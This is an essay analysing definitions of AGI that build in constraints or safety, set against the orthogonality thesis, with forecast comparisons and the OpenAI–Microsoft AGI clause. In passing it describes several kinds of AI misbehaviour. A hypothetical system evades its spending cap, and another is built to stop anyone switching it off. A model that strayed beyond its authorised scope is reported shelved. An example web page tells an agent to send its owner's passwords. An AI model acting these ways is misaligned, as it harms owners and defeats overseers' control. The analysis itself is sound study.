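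The main theorem concerns how much worse a system can do on new data than on the data it has already seen. Its bound includes a term for the complexity of the hypotheses and a term for drift:

2L × (B × V(s₀) + B)

L measures how strongly the system's loss, or error score, depends on V. With the trivial choice V = 0, the theorem applies only if the loss is the same in every state. Even with a sensible V, a bound above 1 is uninformative, because the loss runs from 0 to 1. If L and B are both 1 and V(s₀) is 0, the drift term alone is 2. Reducing L to 0.1 would lower it to 0.2, which could be useful.

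The proof of the theorem also contains a mistake, in the step that estimates how much the average loss can change when a single observation changes. Osmani's estimate is right if only one loss in the sequence changes, but the observation may alter the system's state and therefore every later loss. If all 100 losses in a sequence change by 0.5, the average also changes by 0.5, whereas Osmani's estimate would allow a change of only 0.005. The theorem might still be true, but it needs another proof.

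Another theorem is that systems with several evaluators can do things that no system with one evaluator can. Suppose one evaluator ranks plan A above plan B and another ranks B above A. No single fixed ranking can match both, but a single evaluator could rank the plans differently depending on the situation, just as one traffic rule can require drivers to keep left in Britain and right in France. The two-plan example also seems to break Osmani's own fourth obligation, because it needs the ranking to reverse in the protected part of the evaluator, and an earlier proof uses the same reversal as an example of failing evaluative invariance.

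The theory assumes several of the things that would be hardest to achieve, including a suitable bound on the system's drift and a statistical guarantee that holds even though the data depend on the system's earlier actions. Osmani calls these assumptions "contractual obligations" for anyone who claims to have built such a system. That is a reasonable way to specify what a builder must show, but it doesn't establish that anyone can build one. Osmani accepts that S* may be empty when the environment is chaotic or the constraints are very strict, and suggests softening the constraints, ranking them or letting the system abstain. Softening them would weaken the definition, while abstaining would keep them intact but leave work undone.

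Allowed changes to the environment must also be small, according to some measure of distance. Osmani describes finding a meaningful measure for text or images as a major open challenge. Two web pages might differ by only one sentence, but that sentence could instruct an agent to send its owner's passwords to someone else. Osmani gives a change from ordinary use to attacks of this kind as an example of a regime shift, so the number of changed words would be a poor measure.

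The preprint includes no experiments, but it proposes a test in which the environment becomes harder in one respect, for example by switching more often between standards of evaluation. To pass, a system built on the theory would have to remain stable and keep its protected norms longer than a conventional system with the same data and computing power. Until someone runs such a test, the theory is mainly a list of properties one might want an AGI to have, and two of them need stricter definitions.

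### Work on command

Invariants fixed at the start suit some constraints better than others. A factory may change its safety zones, products and budgets every week. Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022), in *The Holon System*, base their definition on how well a system copes with such changes. They call this "work on command" and describe three abilities:

- The system can respond at any time to a change in its task or operating environment.
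- A change can add a goal to achieve or a constraint to respect.
- The system can use all the relevant knowledge from its earlier tasks with little effort.

In one example, a machine is assembling a product when someone tells it to stop immediately and make a different one. It gets a specification, most of its old tools, a few new ones, and instructions to avoid certain defects and kinds of waste. It has to start on the new product without waiting for engineers to retrain it.

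Steunebrink and colleagues treat generality as the degree to which a system can do this. They also list five features of a useful system, which they say require general intelligence. Such a system performs work on command, operates in environments that have not been artificially simplified, adapts to unfamiliar situations without comprehensive retraining, respects safety constraints, and lets people understand and audit its decisions.

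Respecting safety constraints requires the abilities on this list, but a generally intelligent system could have those abilities and still not respect the constraints. Constraints enter the definition through work on command, because obeying a newly imposed limit is part of doing the task, and a system that ignores the limit has not responded properly to the change.

Holon, the system designed around this definition, uses "compositional" reasoning, which derives the properties of a whole from those of its parts. If each section of a robot's route avoids a forbidden area of the factory floor, the entire route avoids it too. For some safety limits, checking each part is not enough. Ten purchases of $100 may each be within a $500 spending cap but together exceed it, so the system also has to track the total.

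If constraints can change, the definition would have to specify how soon a system must comply with new ones. If a trading program has borrowed $800,000 and its owner lowers the limit to $500,000, the program is immediately over the limit without having borrowed any more. The definition could allow a short period to repay the $300,000 difference. It would also have to specify who may give commands. A system that accepted new limits from anyone would lose its old ones as soon as an attacker told it to ignore them.

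Steunebrink and colleagues thought that systems based on deep learning couldn't work on command because their weights stay fixed after training. This argument was stronger in 2022. A language model with fixed weights can now change what it does when it receives a new specification in the middle of a job, because the instructions are part of its input. The fixed-weights agent could therefore handle many such changes, but it is weak on the third ability, since it keeps no lasting skill from earlier tasks unless its harness saves notes.

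The definition is easier to test than Osmani's. A tester could interrupt a system at random moments, change its goals or limits, and record how long it takes to comply and how often it fails. But the description of Holon doesn't report such a test, so it offers no evidence of how well Holon meets the definition.

### Coherence and learned invariants

A constraint can also apply to what a system knows. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion*, the December 2025 reply to LeCun, uses "interpretation-preserving adaptability" to mean that a system can revise its model of the world while keeping the meaning of its knowledge coherent. When the system fails, it can revise the categories it uses as well as adjust numerical values.

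Suppose a medical system has one category for diabetes and finds that a treatment works for only some patients. Adjusting the dose doesn't help, so the system divides the category into type 1 and type 2, which have different causes. To preserve the interpretation of its existing knowledge, it must work out which of its old conclusions apply to both types and which apply to only one. A system that just replaced the old category might do better on new patients but misinterpret its earlier records.

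Coherence of this kind can affect whether a system keeps other constraints. If a hospital tells a system not to reveal patients' names, and the system later starts identifying patients by number, it has to recognise that revealing a number could break the same rule. The same problem arises for Osmani's invariants, which are supposed to stay fixed even though the representation can change.

The proposal doesn't yet specify how much meaning a system must preserve. Scientific progress sometimes requires abandoning a concept entirely. Chemists were right to give up phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, rather than reinterpret it, but they still had to explain the observations that had led people to believe in it. A reasonable version of the constraint would therefore protect the evidence and reasons for a belief more strictly than the belief itself.

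*From Computation to Coherence*, a philosophical preprint, takes a similar approach, requiring a system to remain coherent in how it interprets symbols, refers to itself and revises its views under norms. Its example is a graph that connects claims to their justifications so that no claim supports itself, directly or indirectly. If the medical system learned that a laboratory had mixed up its samples, it could use the graph to find every conclusion that relied on the affected results.

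Rieckmann defines an AGI as a system that "preserves and applies learned invariants across domains" but depends entirely on external agents for its goals, constraints, updates and retraining. Proportion, for example, is an invariant that someone can learn by doubling a recipe and then use to read a map. The definition avoids comparisons with human minds and claims about consciousness or agency, both of which he thinks hinder measurement and governance.

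The invariants in this definition are things the system has learned about the world, whereas Osmani's are standards that someone specifies beforehand. An intelligent burglar could apply the idea of proportion in many domains, so keeping a learned invariant doesn't show that a system behaves well.

The requirement of complete dependence is more unusual, because it contradicts the autonomy definitions that require a system to choose its own goals. It also conflicts with some learning definitions, since a system that updated itself from experience would no longer depend on others for its updates. The fixed-weights agent fits the definition well, provided it can apply what it knows across domains. But if it began to choose its own goals, it would no longer count as AGI under this definition, even if it kept all its abilities. A regulator who used the definition to decide which systems to supervise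 would then lose authority over the agent just as it became harder to control.

Rieckmann calls the definition falsifiable, though strictly an experiment can falsify only the claim that a particular system meets it. Testing that claim would require a list of invariants, several domains in which to apply them and a pass mark.

### Three kinds of constraint

These proposals protect different things, which fall into three groups.

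| Kind of constraint | Example | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of the system's own knowledge | it doesn't treat a drug as both safe and unsafe for the same patient | logic, evidence and its earlier conclusions |
| Limits set by a user | it spends no more than $500 | the user, who can change the limit |
| Moral or safety norms | it doesn't help anyone make a nerve agent | law, society or the developer, whatever the user wants |

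*General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* and *From Computation to Coherence* are mainly about coherence. So is the part of Rieckmann's definition on learned invariants. Research on command is mainly about limits set by a user, though a user can also impose safety rules. Osmani's invariants can be of any kind, and the mathematics is the same for all of them.

Coherence is the easiest constraint to justify as part of intelligence. A system that lost track of what its own words meant would make worse plans and waste much of what it had learned. But complete consistency is too strict a requirement. If 300 statements could each be true or false, there would be more combinations of truth values than atoms in the observable universe, so no system could check them one by one. People hold contradictory beliefs without losing their general intelligence, and a definition could allow machines some contradictions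 too.

Limits set by a user are less closely connected with intelligence. A system needs ability to understand a limit and to find a good plan within it, but whether it then keeps to the limit may depend on its goals. An employee can understand the expenses policy and still cheat on it. If the limit is part of the task, however, a system that breaks it has not done what the user asked. Moral and safety norms go further, because they can require a system to refuse the task altogether. A definition that includes them can be criticised for presupposing a standard of safety.

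The test cases give different results for each kind of constraint. The router may fail on coherence, because its thousands of separate programs can contradict one another and none of them checks for contradictions. It could still keep to a spending cap if every payment went through one program. The limit-breaker may have perfectly coherent knowledge, including an accurate understanding of the cap it evades. It would then pass a definition based only on coherence but fail one based on user limits.

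The quick learner is harder to judge before it has learned anything, because it has little knowledge to keep coherent and may be too incompetent to break many rules. A later lesson could overwrite an earlier limit, so the tester would have to check the limit again after each new skill. The fixed-weights agent has an advantage here because use doesn't change its training. It could still break a rule if the relevant instruction were lost from its notes, or if someone gave it enough computing power to compare 10,000 plans instead of ten.

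## The objection that constraint definitions presuppose a safety criterion

Anyone who uses a constraint definition has to decide which constraints matter. A critic can object that this decision requires a safety criterion, a standard of acceptable behaviour fixed beforehand. The definition would then present somebody's view of safe conduct as part of the meaning of "intelligence".

Nobody seems to have published this objection in full. Reconstructed, it has four premises:

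1. Every system preserves some constraints and breaks others, so the definition needs a list of the ones that count.
2. Competence itself requires some constraints. Adding these to a learning definition changes nothing, because any system that learns well enough already satisfies them.
3. The remaining constraints are limits that somebody wants kept. Choosing them takes a prior standard of acceptable conduct.
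4. A definition of AGI should leave open whether an AGI is safe.

If the list contains only constraints that competence requires, the constraint definition is just a learning definition. Adding any other constraint makes safety part of what "AGI" means, which contradicts the fourth premise.

### Stating the list

The first premise is hard to deny. If preserving any one constraint is enough, every system qualifies, since even the limit-breaker never spends more money than exists. If a system must preserve every possible constraint, none qualifies, because some constraints conflict, such as keeping a light on all day and keeping it off all day.

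A definition could avoid a list by requiring a system to preserve whatever constraints it started with. Osmani comes close to this by describing the invariants as "identity-preserving" and fixing them at the start. But this requirement only tests for stability, and a stable system can be very dangerous. A system that started with no constraints would pass automatically, and so would one built to stop anyone from switching it off, as long as it kept doing so.

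A better reply is to state the constraints and make them part of any claim about AGI. Majumdar already defines AGI relative to stated tasks and resources, and a constraint definition can add constraints to these. A company would then claim that its system is AGI relative to ten named constraints, and a critic could check each one.

Defining AGI relative to a list of constraints makes claims precise but also multiplies them. Ten candidate constraints can form 1,024 different lists, counting the empty one. A broadly capable system that keeps seven of the ten and breaks three is AGI relative to 128 of those lists but not the other 896. Majumdar concludes that "AGI" can only be a temporary description of competence, tied to particular tasks, standards and budgets. Adding constraints would make the description even more temporary, since laws and users' limits change.

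Breadth definitions and constraint definitions both need a list, of tasks in the first case and constraints in the second, so the objection can't single out constraint definitions for needing one. But stating the list of constraints doesn't explain why a buyer or a regulator should care about that list rather than one of the other 1,023.

### Constraints that competence requires

Suppose the list contained only coherence constraints, such as keeping track of what one's own terms mean. Nobody would need a view about safety to choose them. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) offers a method for choosing. It uses "constraint" to mean a property that general intelligence must have, and it sets four tests for each candidate:

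- any general intelligence would need the property, including one quite unlike a human;
- the property doesn't follow from anything else on the list;
- it belongs to a level of description that no other entry covers;
- at least two independent lines of evidence or theory support it.

The first test is needed because humans are the only example of general intelligence we have to study. Without the test, a researcher could easily mistake a human peculiarity for a requirement for general intelligence.

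Any constraint that passes the first test fits the second premise of the objection. For example, if every general intelligence must be coherent, adding "and it must be coherent" to a correct definition excludes nothing.

Existing learning definitions may not be correct in this sense, though, and a coherence constraint could add something to some of them. Chollet's formalism lets a learner start each task with a blank state. Such a learner could conclude on Monday that a drug is safe for a patient and on Tuesday that it isn't, with no way to notice the conflict. Requiring coherence across tasks would exclude this learner. It would add much less to Wang's definition, which already expects a system to use its past experience.

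A redundant condition can also be useful in testing. Every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, which helps someone who has a protractor but no ruler. Similarly, checking a system for contradictions might be quicker than watching it learn for a year. That is a good reason to measure coherence, but it doesn't require a new definition.

So the critic is roughly right about coherence constraints. They turn a constraint definition into a learning definition with stricter requirements for memory and consistency. The result may be a better learning definition than Chollet's, but it would still count the limit-breaker as AGI if the system learned well and had coherent knowledge.

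### Limits that somebody wants kept

The third premise depends on the gap between "is" and "ought". David Hume complained in 1739 that writers on morality moved from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Osmani, whose theory relies on Hume's point, cites two later versions of it. Henri Poincaré held that premises in the indicative never yield a conclusion in the imperative. G. E. Moore argued that whatever facts one learns about a thing, it still makes sense to ask whether it is good. Osmani also applies Moore's argument to the word "safe".

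Suppose a trading program that borrows more than $1 million has a 5% chance each year of bankrupting its owner. To conclude that the program must borrow less, we need a further premise, such as that a 5% chance of bankruptcy is too high. A pension fund would accept that premise, but a gambler might not.

Hume's gap affects only the choice of a limit. Once someone has set the limit at $1 million, whether the program exceeded it last year is a question of fact. The objection therefore doesn't show that constraint definitions are subjective or untestable.

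The most promising reply to the third premise is to let the user choose the limits. Under "work on command", the system has to respect whatever limits the user sets, so whoever writes the definition doesn't have to decide what is acceptable. But this makes the system controllable, which is different from making it safe. If a user set a $500 cap on a campaign of fake reviews against a rival restaurant, a system that ran the campaign for $450 would have kept its constraint. Refusing would have made it safer but less controllable.

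The reply is also unclear about whether the system must actually keep the limits or only be able to keep them. If the ability is enough, the limit-breaker may qualify, because it understands its spending cap and could probably work within it if a tester rewarded it for doing so. Planning within a budget is a skill, so this version of the requirement is again a test of competence. If the system must actually keep its limits, obedience is part of the definition, and a critic could object that a definition of AGI should leave open whether an AGI does as it is told.

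Part of this difficulty disappears if the limit counts as part of the task. Steunebrink and colleagues quote an engineering definition of a goal as "a constraint on the value history of a state variable over a time interval". By this definition, "keep the reactor at 80 degrees until noon" and "keep spending below $500 until Friday" are the same kind of instruction. A breadth definition could therefore score every task with its limits included. The limit-breaker would lose marks whenever it got round its cap, and the definition would need no separate clause about constraints.

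This doesn't help with unstated limits. People who ask for a cheap flight seldom add that the system mustn't break into the airline's computers. Someone has to decide which unstated limits count, and that does require a standard of acceptable conduct. There is also no obvious standard to adopt. *Position Paper* (2025), on what to expect from AGI agents, argues that nobody can rigorously define a unique set of human values for a machine to share.

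The people affected by the technology could help to choose the constraints. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, want those people to have a say in defining it. They don't think it is enough for experts to explain their choices openly, because most people lack the specialist knowledge to turn an explanation into a real alternative. They compare this with international climate reports, where 89% of the government reviews of the summary for policymakers come from developed countries. A fairer process would make a list of constraints more legitimate, but it would still be a way of arriving at a standard of conduct, as in the third premise.

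### Whether an AGI could be unsafe

A defender of constraint definitions has the most to gain by rejecting the fourth premise, that a definition should leave open whether an AGI is safe. The table below applies three possible definitions to the limit-breaker, the narrow controller and a capable system that behaves well. It assumes that the list contains the limits set for each system's own work.

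| System | Breadth alone | Constraints alone | Breadth and constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit-breaker | AGI | not AGI | not AGI |
| Narrow controller | not AGI | AGI | not AGI |
| Capable system that keeps its limits | AGI | AGI | AGI |

Adding a constraint requirement to a breadth definition changes the classification only of systems that, like the limit-breaker, are capable but break limits. These are the systems that worry people most. If "AGI" excludes them, "Will AGI be safe?" has a trivial answer, and anyone who is worried has to ask the same question about equally capable systems that don't qualify.

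*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) favours Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which contains no safety requirement, because it "measures what matters for control". If two agents have incompatible goals, the one better at achieving goals in many environments is more likely to get its way, whether or not it respects any limits, so anyone trying to predict the outcome needs a word for that ability.

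Including good conduct in the definition can also mislead people. In 1938, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described "persuasive definitions", which give a familiar word a new descriptive meaning while keeping its emotional force, in order to redirect people's attitudes. In one of his examples, someone who thinks that people admire book learning too much may say that true culture is imaginative sensitivity, hoping that people will admire that instead.

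"AGI" is an emotionally charged term. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. With a constraint definition, a company could call its own cautious system AGI to gain prestige and deny the label to a rival's system. Since AGI also frightens people, a company could use the same definition to reassure them that a reckless system isn't AGI.

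An author can offer a persuasive definition honestly by proposing it openly and giving reasons for it. Osmani does something like this by stating that "AGI" has a strictly formal sense in the theory and that the theory makes no claim about any existing system. But readers may mistake "AGI preserves its safety constraints" for a discovery about powerful machines when it only follows from the definition.

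### The orthogonality thesis

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which he named in 2012, gives a reason to think that very capable but unsafe systems are possible. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The usual example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

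In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis because he thinks the literal version is false. For example, an agent that wanted to be much less intelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long, and one that needed twenty years to check what its goal was couldn't function. He excludes such goals and argues that highly intelligent agents could have almost any other goal.

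His argument begins with the theoretical agent AIXI, which maximises whatever reward it receives. If someone replaced its reward for curing diseases with one for making paperclips, AIXI would pursue the new goal just as well.

Nobody can build AIXI, so Armstrong imagines an agent with similar powers that has to design a practical machine to pursue its goal. If it succeeds, a practical machine with that goal is possible. Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible for a particular goal must believe that no society could ever build an efficient one, even with a million years, enormous resources and a strong motive, and Armstrong finds that extraordinarily hard to believe.

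This argument is about what could exist. Armstrong admits that it doesn't prove people could build every such agent, and he makes no claim about how often intelligence and good goals would go together. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) goes further and concludes that, if the thesis is right, we shouldn't expect any correlation between a machine's intelligence and how closely its goals match our values. That doesn't follow, because a person with any level of education could in principle have any income, but educated people still tend to earn more. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more careful and takes the thesis to mean that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare.

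The fourth premise needs only the weaker claim. If even a few very capable systems could be unsafe, people need to be able to describe them as both capable and unsafe. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than earlier models at staying within its authorised scope. In September 2026, however, the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable but did worse in tests of whether it stayed within scope, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Such evidence supports the premise more directly than the orthogonality thesis does, because it concerns how a system behaves, whatever its final goals.

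The thesis also depends on what "intelligence" means. Armstrong uses the word for efficiency at achieving goals in general situations, so it is hardly surprising that intelligence in his sense doesn't determine the goals. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "instrumentality thesis" for this view of intelligence as a means to whatever ends an agent has. They point out that intelligence could instead include the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing, in which case devoting oneself to paperclips would be a sign of low intelligence.

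Someone who holds that view has no reason to accept orthogonality as an argument for the fourth premise. But calling the paperclip machine unintelligent wouldn't make it any worse at acquiring steel, money or power, and people would still need a name for that ability.

### Reason and evolution as sources of values

A more serious challenge to orthogonality comes from the idea that reason itself commits every agent to moral conduct. Alan Gewirth argued for this in *Reason and Morality* (1978), roughly as follows:

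1. An agent acts to achieve its purposes.
2. It can't achieve them without freedom and well-being, so it must regard these as necessary goods.
3. It must therefore claim a right to them.
4. Its only ground for that claim is that it is an agent with purposes.
5. Other agents have the same ground, so consistency requires it to grant them the same right.

Armstrong reports that the researcher A. Kornai considers this a worthwhile starting point for thinking about the morality of AI. *Safety without alignment* (2023), which Kornai co-wrote, proposes basing safety on an agent's own logical reasoning instead of on human values. This is attractive because the safeguard would strengthen as the agent became more capable, while other safeguards might become easier to evade.

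If Gewirth is right, the objection to constraint definitions faces two problems. Coherence alone would supply some moral limits, so nobody would have to choose them, contrary to the third premise. The fourth premise would also keep open a possibility that doesn't exist, because no fully coherent AGI could violate people's freedom.

The third step is the weakest, because an agent can need something without claiming a right to it. A chess player may need her opponent to overlook a threat, but she doesn't think he has a duty to overlook it. An AI system could try to protect its freedom without believing that anyone owed it freedom. Even an agent that accepted the whole argument might act against it, as people often act against principles they accept. Gewirth's principle also wouldn't establish particular limits, such as a $500 cap. It therefore offers little support for a constraint definition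 that protects users' budgets, though it would matter greatly for moral norms if someone could repair the third step.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against the orthogonality thesis on biological grounds. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. The paper concludes that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden, and it calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate.

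The biology gives a reason to expect an intelligent agent to have some values, but much less reason to expect those values to be good for anyone else. Soon after hatching, for example, a common cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest, which suits the cuckoo's needs very well and is fatal to the host's young.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which uses science fiction to study how robots should behave, makes a similar claim from data. It suggests that systems acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, and that this makes the paperclip scenario unlikely. That would be reassuring about the systems people are likely to build. But current language models learn from human writing, and their developers usually train them to behave well, so the pattern might not hold for systems made in other ways. A tendency towards common sense also allows for exceptions, which the fourth premise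 is meant to let people discuss.

Some researchers make the opposite mistake and define AGI in a way that nearly rules safety out. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) distinguishes AGI from narrow AI by its ability to modify itself without restriction. It argues that no algorithm can decide, for every system known to be safe now, whether that system will still be safe after its next modification. The paper concludes that a system cannot have both unrestricted self-modification and lasting, verifiable safety, and that a system is no longer general once it stops changing itself for good.

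Like Majumdar's use of Rice's theorem, this result rules out only a method that works for every system. A particular AI could refuse any modification it couldn't prove safe. It would then not be general in the paper's sense, but that is a reason to doubt the definition. People can't rewrite their own brains at will, and hardly anyone would say they therefore lack general intelligence.

*Position Paper* is more moderate. It argues that an AGI will need open-ended behaviour, autonomy and lifelong learning, and that these will inevitably make it capable of dangerous behaviour. Even if that is true of every AGI, it doesn't determine how any of them will behave. Surgeons have the skills to kill their patients, but nearly all use those skills to help them.

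### AGI as a thick concept

Someone could also reject the fourth premise by treating AGI as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling an act "cruel", for example, describes it as causing suffering and also condemns it, whereas thin concepts such as "good" and "wrong" evaluate but hardly describe. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence is a thick concept, like health and well-being, and that AGI is one too. In their account, it includes a description of certain tasks or abilities and a judgment about what counts as good machine behaviour. A definition that requires safe behaviour might then only be spelling out a judgment that the concept already contained.

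To support this view, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues identify values in several definitions that look purely technical. OpenAI's charter favours paid work over unpaid. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks, which ranks the mental above the physical. Two prominent researchers claimed in 2023 that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, although the models were poor at arithmetic and sticking to facts. The claim implies that those abilities are less important, but the researchers didn't explain why. Even a preference for measurable things may favour large institutions, since less powerful groups sometimes protect what they value by arguing that it can't be measured.

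The examples are convincing, and a defender of constraint definitions can use them to argue that if every definition of AGI reflects values, it is unfair to criticise one for including safety. But choosing tasks that people value determines what a system must be able to do, while requiring safe conduct determines how it must use its abilities.

OpenAI's definition doesn't settle whether a system that meets it is safe, because a machine could outperform people at most paid work and also defraud its customers. A definition that requires the machine not to defraud anyone partly settles the question in advance, since any system that meets it is safe in that respect.

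A thick concept also need not evaluate everything about a thing. "Skilful" is a term of praise, but a detective can call someone a skilful burglar without approving of burglary. People use "intelligent" in much the same way when they call a criminal intelligent. So even if AGI is a thick concept, its evaluative part might concern only how well a system solves problems.

In a footnote on whether a machine must think as humans do to achieve what humans achieve, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that it is bad practice to settle an open empirical question by definition. Their argument supports the fourth premise, because whether very capable systems tend to respect limits is also an open empirical question.

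Blili-Hamelin and colleagues offer better support for constraint definitions when they discuss "inductive risk", the idea that when a mistake would do serious harm to society, that harm should affect how much evidence people require before they accept a scientific claim. They extend the idea to definitions of AGI, which can influence what people build and whom it benefits. Morris and colleagues already consider such effects to some extent when they warn about Suleyman's $1 million test. If companies are going to compete to build whatever "AGI" means, there is some reason to include limits in the definition.

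This is probably the best argument for putting safety in the definition, but a company can commit to building only safe AGI without changing what "AGI" means. Similarly, an airline can require its aircraft to be airworthy without denying that an unairworthy one is an aircraft.

### Dangerous systems that are "not AGI"

Anyone arguing from consequences also has to consider how people might exploit the definition. Suppose a law requires anyone who operates an AGI to report accidents and admit inspectors, and defines an AGI as a broadly capable system that keeps certain limits. A system that breaks those limits isn't an AGI under this law, so its operator doesn't have to report accidents or admit inspectors. A road safety law would have the same flaw if it defined a car as a vehicle with working brakes.

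The law could even reward carelessness. If a system counts as AGI only when it breaks its limits in at most 1% of runs, a developer with a failure rate of 0.9% has to admit the inspectors, but could avoid inspection by letting the rate rise to 1.1%.

Lawmakers can avoid this by applying the law to every system above a certain level of capability and requiring those systems to meet the limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes an industry-wide approach that separates the systems covered from the limits they must meet in this way. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI published it on 30 November 2026. Before building a system beyond a given capability threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how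 accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. For the first threshold, the safeguards would focus on whether people can monitor the model's behaviour.

Under such a scheme, an untrustworthy system that passes the threshold is still subject to the rules. OpenAI adds that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Nobody could express that worry if "AGI" already meant a system that stays within its limits.

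A list of constraints is more appropriate in rules that grant permission to use a system. A hospital could reasonably require AI systems to stay within stated limits throughout testing before allowing them to adjust insulin doses. It would need a safety criterion to write those limits, and it could reject a system that exceeded them without deciding whether the system was AGI.

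## What changes in practice when the definition changes

Forecasters, lawyers and regulators each need a definition that someone can apply on a given date. The definitions they choose affect the predicted dates for AGI, payments between companies, and which developers have legal duties.

### Three forecasts and what each one predicts

Three forecasts from 2026 refer to different events. In July, the combined predictions of users on the website Metaculus put the first "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey that spring gave 2050 for AGI.

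The weakest criteria appear in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, an early version of the "weakly general" question. A single system must be able to do four things that a typical college-educated person finds easy:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award;
- score at least 90% on sentences that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
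- reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics from pictures of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

The system must, for example, be unified enough to explain its answer to an SAT problem, a condition meant to exclude something like the router. The limit on training data could exclude a language model however good it is at mathematics, because a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams. The August 2028 date is therefore partly a prediction about whether anyone will build and test a system that meets these conditions. In late October 2025 the estimate on *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) was 17 October 2027. It has since moved ten months later, although models have improved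 a great deal.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a prediction-market copy of the question, defines the "first general AI system" by criteria that need only be achievable by "at least some humans". The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it and can send images and audio. It must also answer questions in many fields of expertise and have general robotic abilities. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes this definition as both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other work, so the robotics requirement could delay the date when a system qualifies. But a system could satisfy the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

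Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses an economic definition. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. For the forecast, AGI exists when more than half of the panel agree that it does.

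The panel's median date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the chance of AGI by 2050 would be roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5). AGI would then become more likely than not in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

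The two Metaculus questions are the best comparison because much the same community answers both. Changing the definition moves the forecast date by a little over four years.

The October 2032 and 2050 forecasts use different definitions and come from different forecasters. The institute's standard is harder in most respects, since a system that fell short in even one occupation would fail it, but it doesn't require a robot. The difference in forecasters probably matters too. 80,000 Hours thinks that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. It also describes a 2022 survey of 33 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting political events. Their median estimate was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 under the Metaculus definition, so they would presumably expect a 50% chance only after that.

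If forecasters like these still held that view, the definition would explain at most about two years of the gap between 2032 and 2050. But they answered before ChatGPT came out, and many people have shortened their estimates since. So the definition could explain anything from very little of the gap to most of it. To find out, someone would have to ask both groups both questions.

Wording can also change answers when the requirements are almost the same. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The second question was about whole occupations, but occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do nearly every occupation. The 69-year difference suggests that people were responding partly to the wording.

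Using one definition for everyone removes this problem. FutureSearch compares named researchers using roughly one definition, the automation of most purely cognitive labour at better quality, speed and cost than humans. Any large disagreement that remains is mostly about the world rather than about what AGI means.

Forecasts on narrower questions are also easier to check, and can be checked sooner than a forecast of AGI in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. All three groups answered the same question, so the nine-year spread can't come from the definition. They also all expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be between three and four hours. METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes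 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. In its announcement, OpenAI said it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Under a rule quoted in Interconnects' *AGI is what you want it to be*, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover a system once OpenAI's board decided that it was AGI.

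The contract let OpenAI end Microsoft's rights to future technology by declaring that it had achieved AGI. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was very open to dispute. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies was more specific. According to the summary of that report in The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also generate the maximum returns due to early investors, about $100 billion. Accounts differ on whether the systems must have generated the profit already. The model described in heise online's *General artificial intelligence* does generate it, while the passage that Willison quotes requires only "the ability to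 generate" it, which OpenAI could claim years before earning the money.

A profit threshold makes sense as a financial term, though it is a poor definition of intelligence. It would have let Microsoft keep its access until OpenAI could at least pay its early investors everything they were entitled to. The threshold also made it harder for OpenAI to leave the arrangement by announcing a breakthrough.

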